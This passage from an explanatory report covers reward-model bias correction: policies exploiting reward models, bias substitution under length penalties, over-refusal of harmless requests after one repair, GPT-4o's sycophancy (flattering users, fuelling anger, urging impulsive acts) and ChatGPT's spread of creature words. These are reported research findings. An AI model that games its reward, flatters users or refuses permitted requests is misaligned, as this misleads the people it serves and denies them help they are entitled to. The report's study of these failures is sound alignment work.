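Overlapping rules could also punish one behavior several times. Five of the 20 counseling rules concern unrequested explanations of how a symptom or technique works. If all five were active, one such explanation could lower a reply's score by 2.5 points, even when the patient would have found it useful. A benchmark average may not reveal this overcorrection.

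### Retraining on the discovered behaviors

A list of exploited behaviors, with examples of each, can also help repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tested whether such a repair would make the penalties unnecessary. In each new training pair, the winner broke none of the 20 counseling rules and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. The loser was a response to the same prompt, but it broke at least one rule. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model.

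Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the researchers trained a policy against the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. Dynalize found 15 penalties when run with the new reward model, and the combination gave better results than the reward model alone.

The researchers describe these behaviors as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some are clearly new, such as ending a conversation with a single curt word like "Night." That may be an overcorrection, since many of the original rules targeted long-winded replies. But the new list still includes asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before a question and offering a menu of answers. The retraining seems to have left some of the targeted biases in place and left room for new ones.

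How the pairs were built may have contributed. The original reward model helped choose the winners, so any unlisted bias could carry over into the new data. The judge's verdicts, rather than new judgments from psychologists, determined which responses lost. The nearly unchanged test accuracy is also weak evidence of whether the repair worked, because a test of ordinary comparisons may contain few examples of the targeted habits. A direct test would compare pairs of responses that differ only in one of those habits.

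One round of targeted retraining was not enough in this experiment. The researchers tried it only once and only for counseling, so the result does not show that retraining fails in general. Repeated rounds might work better, particularly if psychologists labeled the policy's newest responses each time. Other researchers cannot easily check this, because the conversations and the reward model are private.

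Baldo and colleagues argue that evolving penalties take less computation because they avoid retraining the reward model and restarting the policy. But the penalty judge had to read about 100,000 responses over 200 steps, and the larger model searched for new flaws about 40 times. They did not test what the same amount of computation would achieve if used for several rounds of retraining.

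## How suppressing one bias shifts others

Hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" lengthen an answer, so a length penalty also penalizes hedging, and a policy trained with it may start to sound more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues named this kind of side effect and tested for it in a full training run.

### Two ways a length penalty moves other features

The covariance rule gives the size of the side effect. Subtracting λ times the length L from the reward changes the average of any other feature g by about

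−(λ/β) · Cov_ref(g, L).

The formula does not depend on how the reward model scores g. Suppose length and confidence, both measured in standard deviations, have a covariance of −0.4. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the length penalty raises confidence by 0.8 standard deviations, even if the reward model gives confidence no weight. The formula is exact when the features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

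The penalty can leave confidence higher than it would be after training without the penalty, but no higher than it was before training. In the earlier example, the reward was quality plus half of length, and the two had a correlation of 0.5. This version adds confidence, which has a correlation of −0.4 with length and none with quality. The table shows how many standard deviations each feature moves from the reference policy at β = 0.5.

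| Penalty weight on length | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.4 | +1.5 |

Without a penalty, the growth in length lowers confidence. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the length bias exactly and returns confidence to its starting level. Only a larger penalty raises confidence above that level. Calibrating the reward on length would have the same effect here as a penalty of 1.

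Quality falls partly because the corrected reward varies less, so the policy moves less. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 cuts the KL divergence from 3.5 to 2.0 nats. Lowering β to about 0.38 restores the original divergence, and quality then rises by 2.65 instead of 2.0. The correction therefore looks harmful at a fixed β but helpful at a fixed KL divergence.

When training runs to a fixed KL divergence, removing a length bias can also shift features unrelated to length. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, all independent and equally variable. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, each rises by 1.15 standard deviations. If the developer removes length from the reward, confidence and quality each rise by 1.41. The policy then exploits confidence more, although quality also improves more. GRPO can produce this effect without any change to β, because it usually rescales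 the rewards.

### A training run with three penalty weights

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another*. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 GRPO steps per run. All runs used a KL weight of 0.02 and a maximum response length of 256 tokens.

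To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also tested multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU. Their main measure of sycophancy was how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user challenged it.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
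| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With λ = 8, the changes in the first four rows were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is quite uncertain. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no clear change. The researchers suggest that sycophancy was already too high to rise much, but at 65% it still had considerable room to do so.

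Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for 4. A shift toward confident wording does not by itself explain why the policy got more questions wrong.

The clear harm also appeared only under the stronger penalty, λ = 8, where responses were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. With λ = 4, responses were about as long as the starting model's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from chance with four seeds. This fits the worked example, in which confidence rises above its starting level only when the penalty more than cancels the length bias.

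### Other explanations for the result

Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so ordinary RLHF did not cause the damage. A uniform rise in the stated probabilities cannot explain it either, because adding a few points to every probability would not have changed how often right answers outranked wrong ones.

A general loss of ability seems unlikely, since MMLU accuracy held steady. But MMLU required only a single-letter answer, so it might not reveal damage to a model's ability to write out an answer.

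Shorter answers may also leave less room to reason. *Learning to Learn from Context* suggests this explanation for a similar loss of accuracy, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test it directly. The TriviaQA test counts against this explanation because it asks for one best guess and a probability, a format that normally involves little reasoning. A stronger test would record the length of the trivia answers and check whether accuracy recovers when the penalized policy has to reason at length before answering.

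The penalized policy might also have refused more questions, which would lower its accuracy. The researchers did not count refusals but consider this explanation unlikely. The rise in stated confidence somewhat supports their view, since a refusal would not normally come with a stated confidence of 84%.

The experiment also does not show whether the reward model caused the change. Skywork-Llama-8B penalizes hedged answers heavily, so when the policy was under pressure to be brief, dropping hedges would both shorten its responses and raise their scores. Confirming the reward model's role would require comparing the trained policy's responses at equal length and checking that the more confident ones score higher, a test the researchers propose but did not run.

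*Reward Bias Substitution* describes an independent audit showing that this reward model has other exploitable biases. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored 10 that a stronger language model disfavored, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit did not cover confidence.

### Classifying the outcome of a correction

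Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check whether true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any unwanted feature besides the targeted one changed.

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
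| Unchanged | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the λ = 8 run as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the other unwanted feature.

The definition counts any change in the other feature, even a decrease, but the direction of the change matters as much as whether it occurs. In the paper's simulated example of harmful substitution, the second unwanted feature became less common. A correction that shortens responses and also reduces flattery would count as a contaminated success at best, though most developers would welcome both changes.

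Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. Suppose a reward model's score falls with length among very short answers and rises with length among longer ones. A developer who measures the slope on very short answers will conclude that the reward model penalizes length and will add a bonus for it. In one of the paper's simulations, changing only the average length of the responses used to fit the correction turned a harmful substitution into a contaminated success.

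### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by measuring how often it picks the better response or whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set.

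The proof uses one reward model and four reference policies. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but only quality is valuable. The correction removes length from the reward. The three features are independent in the test set, but length is correlated with the other two in different ways in the reference policies' responses. The table shows how the correction changes the trained policy at β = 1.

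| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every row uses the same test set, reward model and correction, so the test scores are identical. The outcome depends on which features occur together in the policy's initial responses, and the test set contains no information about that.

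A developer who knows β can partly get around this by sampling the test responses from the reference policy and weighting each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

Despite the theorem, a fixed test can still identify weak reward models, even when it misses the side effects of a particular correction. In an earlier study that the paper cites, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

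By a companion theorem, a developer can tell the outcomes apart using only the trained policies' responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcome categories depend only on average true reward and average feature levels, which the developer can measure on those responses. The developer still needs a good measure of true reward and a list of unwanted features. A change in a feature can go unnoticed if the feature is missing from the list, or if its average stays the same while its extremes become more common.

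### Published corrections under best-of-N

The researchers then applied two published length corrections, direction removal and calibration, to five reward models and used each model to select the best of 64 answers to a prompt. As noted earlier, calibration often strengthened the link between length and reward among answers to the same prompt.

The length-adjusted win rates below compare answers chosen with each correction against answers chosen without it, so a correction that makes no difference scores 50%. The last three columns give accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

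| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removal | Math, uncorrected | Math, calibration | Math, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

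Calibration significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. Direction removal raised it for four but also caused the largest drop, for the AllenAI model. Most of the differences are small, and the length adjustment is imperfect. In another study, telling a model to write longer or shorter answers moved its length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

Three of the paper's five authors had also helped develop direction removal, and they tested calibration at only one strength, without tuning it for each reward model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. It also doesn't directly show substitution, because nobody measured the confidence or sycophancy of the selected answers, and the losses could equally come from overcorrection.

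The paper also surveys 30 works on correcting reward model biases and finds that none reported enough evidence to show that its mitigation worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the best-of-64 test above. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policies sounded.

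The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that all these corrections failed. Some of its classifications are also debatable. For example, it counts one length penalty as a failure because the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%, although the method's developers had called that drop statistically insignificant.

The survey found conflicting evidence about *ODIN*, the method that gives quality and length separate outputs. In two later re-implementations, it showed no advantage over an ordinary reward model. One compared policies whose responses differed in average length, which the original study had avoided. In the other, the ODIN policy did worse than its starting model, so the training may have failed.

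### Length and endorsement of the user

A length penalty could also make a model more agreeable if agreeing takes fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this link in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model labeled whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior.

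Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjustment for the model and the post. The separate one-word verdict that the models gave on each post had no reliable relationship with response length.

About 39% of the responses endorsed the author, so the covariance between length and endorsement is roughly 0.39 · 0.61 · (−124.5), or about −30 characters. By the first-order formula, a penalty of 0.001 points per character at β = 0.5 would raise the endorsement rate by about 6 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the formula requires the covariance among one policy's responses to the same prompt, and this dataset has a single response per model and post.

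A length penalty might also reduce sycophancy. Another study that the paper cites found that a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's length bias also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. The only way to know the effect on a given policy is to measure it, and the GRPO runs showed no clear effect in either direction.

### Other reported cases

The closest independent check on the GRPO experiment is a study by Miao and colleagues (2025). According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, they applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models, using PPO and a different reward model. Response quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. They illustrated this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused the excessive refusal.

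In an older experiment, separate reward models scored relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. Giving more weight to relevance made responses shorter and lowered their scores on the other two. Those scores came from the reward models used in training, so they are weak evidence about true quality. Similarly, image classifiers trained to ignore one misleading cue, such as the background, can come to rely more on another.

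A learned repair can have a similar side effect. One 2026 study reweighted a reward model's training data to improve its scores on a benchmark, but accuracy on an easy set of comparisons about safe responses fell by 44 percentage points. The study traced the drop to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The repaired model had apparently learned to favor short refusals of harmless requests.

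### Are hard constraints and learned repairs equally exposed?

The outcome categories apply to any correction, because they depend only on the policies before and after it. The side-effect formula also applies to more than fixed penalties. In the normal-distribution example, confidence rises by 0.4 for each standard deviation by which a correction shortens responses, whether the developer used a fixed penalty, a required average length or a calibrated reward. A hard constraint therefore does not avoid the side effect if it produces the same length as a penalty.

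A required average length keeps responses from becoming far shorter than intended, which can happen with a badly chosen penalty. Training with Li and colleagues' length-rescaling method can improve chat scores while keeping length near its starting level, but their benchmark results do not show whether confidence or flattery changed.

But the requirement controls only length. In the example, with average length held at its starting level, confidence still rises by 0.4 standard deviations at β = 0.5 and by 0.8 at β = 0.25. The better answers in the example tend to be more confident than others of the same length, so confidence keeps rising as the policy improves. A developer who wants to control both features needs a requirement for each.

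A cap on the length of individual responses may behave differently, because it affects only the longest ones. Every GRPO run had a 256-token cap, and confidence did not rise in the runs without a penalty. This is some evidence that the cap alone was harmless, but there were no uncapped runs for comparison, and a tighter cap would cut off more responses.

One advantage of learned repairs is that new training pairs can teach a reward model about several features at once, for example by including short, hedged answers that are preferred to longer, overconfident ones. A repair aimed at a single feature doesn't protect against shifts in other biases. If it removes more than the bias, as calibration does when better answers are longer, it has the same side effects as an excessive penalty.

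It is unclear how much these differences matter in practice, because the full training experiment tested only a fixed penalty, with one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. A fair comparison would apply a required average, a fixed penalty and a retrained reward model to the same policy, adjust all three to produce the same response length, and then measure confidence, sycophancy and accuracy.

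### A checklist for testing corrections

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have corrected a bias should do the following:

1. Use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the resulting responses with those from the uncorrected reward model.
2. Measure true quality with a judge that does not share the reward model's criteria.
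3. Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of them the correction targets.
4. Report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the correction, since a narrower spread weakens optimization.
5. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.
6. Measure any remaining correlation among answers to the same prompt, not just across the whole dataset.
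7. Fit the correction on at least two kinds of data, such as human and AI labels, and check that the outcome is the same.

If quality falls, they suggest repeating the test with the correction at partial strength. If quality improves at half strength, the correction targeted the right feature but went too far. If no strength improves quality, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developer needs a different correction.

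Most of these checks take little compute with best-of-N, but a correction that passes could still fail in a long training run. Passing shows only that the measured features did not get worse. The GRPO experiment used a single reference policy, and its list of features did not include refusals, the problem that Miao and colleagues reported under a similar penalty.

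## Fixes in released ChatGPT models: flattery and creature words

OpenAI has twice used a written instruction to curb a bias in a ChatGPT model while working on a slower fix. The first bias was flattery, which rose sharply after an update in April 2025. The second was a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures, which grew over several model generations before OpenAI explained it in April 2026. Both instructions went into the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

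### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

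Suppose, using invented numbers, that the combined reward scores a flattering response 0.30 points below a plain one, and that three planned changes each narrow the gap by 0.12. With any one change, the flattering response still scores 0.18 points lower and becomes rarer in training, but with all three it scores 0.06 higher and becomes more common. OpenAI did not publish its actual reward weights. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

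Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval would score well on both the trial and the reward signal. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the user data. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published principles for model behavior discouraged sycophancy.

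The trial users may have liked something other than the flattery. In a 1,500-person experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual.

### The prompt change and the rollback

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

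The software developer Simon Willison published both prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe." The new one included instructions to be both warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the flattery. The company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

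OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. The company published no sycophancy rates from before and after the change, and it began the rollback within a day. The rollback reversed all the training changes at once, so it does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI later wrote that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than further training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also warned in an interview with Fortune (2025) that a model told not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid only the obvious kind. A policy can similarly reword flattery to escape a detector, though Adler was giving a warning, not reporting a finding.

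After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. An optional early-testing phase would let more users report problems. Most of these measures make a bias easier to catch, and only the new weighting of feedback would change the reward.

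### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI made a deeper fix with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, much like the detector-based penalties described earlier. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the main model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

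These figures compare two different models. OpenAI gave no results for a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score, so other differences between the models could explain part of the drop. If the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test scores, the test would also miss any flattery the grader overlooks.

Outside tests also found improvement, but a smaller problem remained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface and pushed back more, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. In early October, the researchers also repeated 14 prompts from an August test, using OpenAI's developer interface. GPT-4o behaved about as before, while the pattern for GPT-5 had completely reversed, so a score for a released model can go out of date within weeks.

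OpenAI had meanwhile made GPT-5 warmer in ChatGPT because users found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's notice and mentions small touches such as "Good question" and internal tests that showed no rise in sycophancy. Moonshot had banned "Good question" when it trained Kimi K2, so the two companies differed on where politeness becomes flattery.

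In September 2026, the strongest models still gave in to persistent users. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user sent five messages to press for agreement, praise or a favorable draft. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of 390 such conversations. Rates across the eight models tested ranged from 26.2% to 64.4%. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of single answers would have missed most of them.

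These rates do not estimate how often people encounter sycophancy in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. The rates also cannot be compared with OpenAI's own scores from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), its August safety report on ChatGPT's default models, covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no separate sycophancy score. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

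### How creature words spread

The second case concerns creature words in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, and that the company then checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

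Most of the goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared training responses to the same task, some with creature words and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This is good evidence of an incentive to use creature words, but it does not show that the reward favored the words themselves, because the reward was supposed to favor playfulness and a goblin metaphor is one way to be playful.

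OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. For example, if the rate triples from 3% to 9% with the prompt, it might triple from 0.04% to 0.12% without it. The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update made under one prompt can change its answers under another.

Reused training data gave the habit a second way to spread. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses that earlier models wrote, and some of the rewarded responses contained creature words. A model can learn the habit from such responses even after the original reward is gone. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not train a model without the creature-word examples for comparison,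 so it is unclear how much of the spread they caused.

Fine-tuning on example responses may contribute to sycophancy too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several families of models at successive stages of training. Emotional validation and indirect answers jumped at the fine-tuning stage in every family. Another form of sycophancy, accepting the user's framing, was present before that stage. Fixing only the preference reward would leave those sources in place.

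### A written rule for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored these words and filtered out examples containing them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the words as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt.

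The instruction, quoted by Willison (2026), bans talk of six named creatures and all others unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it appeared in the files OpenAI published with Codex.

Nothing outside the model enforces this, so it is not a hard constraint despite its strict wording. A filter could block the word "pigeon", but it would also block answers to questions about pigeons. The exception lets the model judge which uses are legitimate. OpenAI had the same problem when it searched the training data, where most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

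OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature words back, which implies that the model still has the habit. The April account has no results for a model trained after OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, so it doesn't show whether those changes were enough.

Filtering is also more promising for creature words than for flattery, because flattery has no fixed vocabulary. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic.

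### Controlled tests of prompts

In both cases OpenAI could deploy a written rule without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI did not publish how often the same model produced flattery or creature words with and without the rule, so neither case shows how well the rule worked. The cases also do not show that retraining works better, because OpenAI never compared it with the rule on the same model.

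In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did run such a comparison on a small model. They trained it to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse lowered the rate to 26.2%, so the instruction suppressed most of the learned behavior but not all of it.

Prompts can also greatly affect sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their tests with a prompt that put accuracy first and another that asked for accuracy and warmth. They also used 110 conversations to test whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings, described them accurately and left decisions to the user. The last column shows how often it failed to do so.

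| Model and system prompt | Sycophantic | Poor acknowledgment of the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary prompt | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |

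The accuracy-first prompt nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy but made many replies cold or dismissive, so an instruction can cause bias substitution just as a penalty can. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate in the last column rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. The prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem. However, the researchers had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. OpenAI's emergency prompt for GPT-4o had also asked for both.

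Zhao and colleagues also studied how habits spread, partly because of OpenAI's goblins. They fine-tuned two models, of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on each of four behaviors under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 trained models. One behavior was to include the word "Goblin" in every answer. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant," the habit spread widely to other prompts. It stayed more confined when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. This distance correlated with how confined the habit stayed, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

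By that rule, a prompt as distinctive as the Nerdy one should have kept the creature words fairly contained. Training history may explain why it did not. When the researchers taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained it again under another prompt, the habit spread much further, and the gap between the rate of creature words under the training prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. ChatGPT models already used creature words more often from GPT-5.1 onward, so later training under the Nerdy prompt may have reinforced a habit that was no longer tied to that prompt. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, so they make this explanation plausible but do not confirm it.

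To limit the spread during training, the same study tested a KL penalty for departing from the model's behavior under a chosen reference persona. This targets the spread more directly than an ordinary KL penalty does. In a reinforcement learning experiment where models had learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of cases, the penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept the gains in accuracy.
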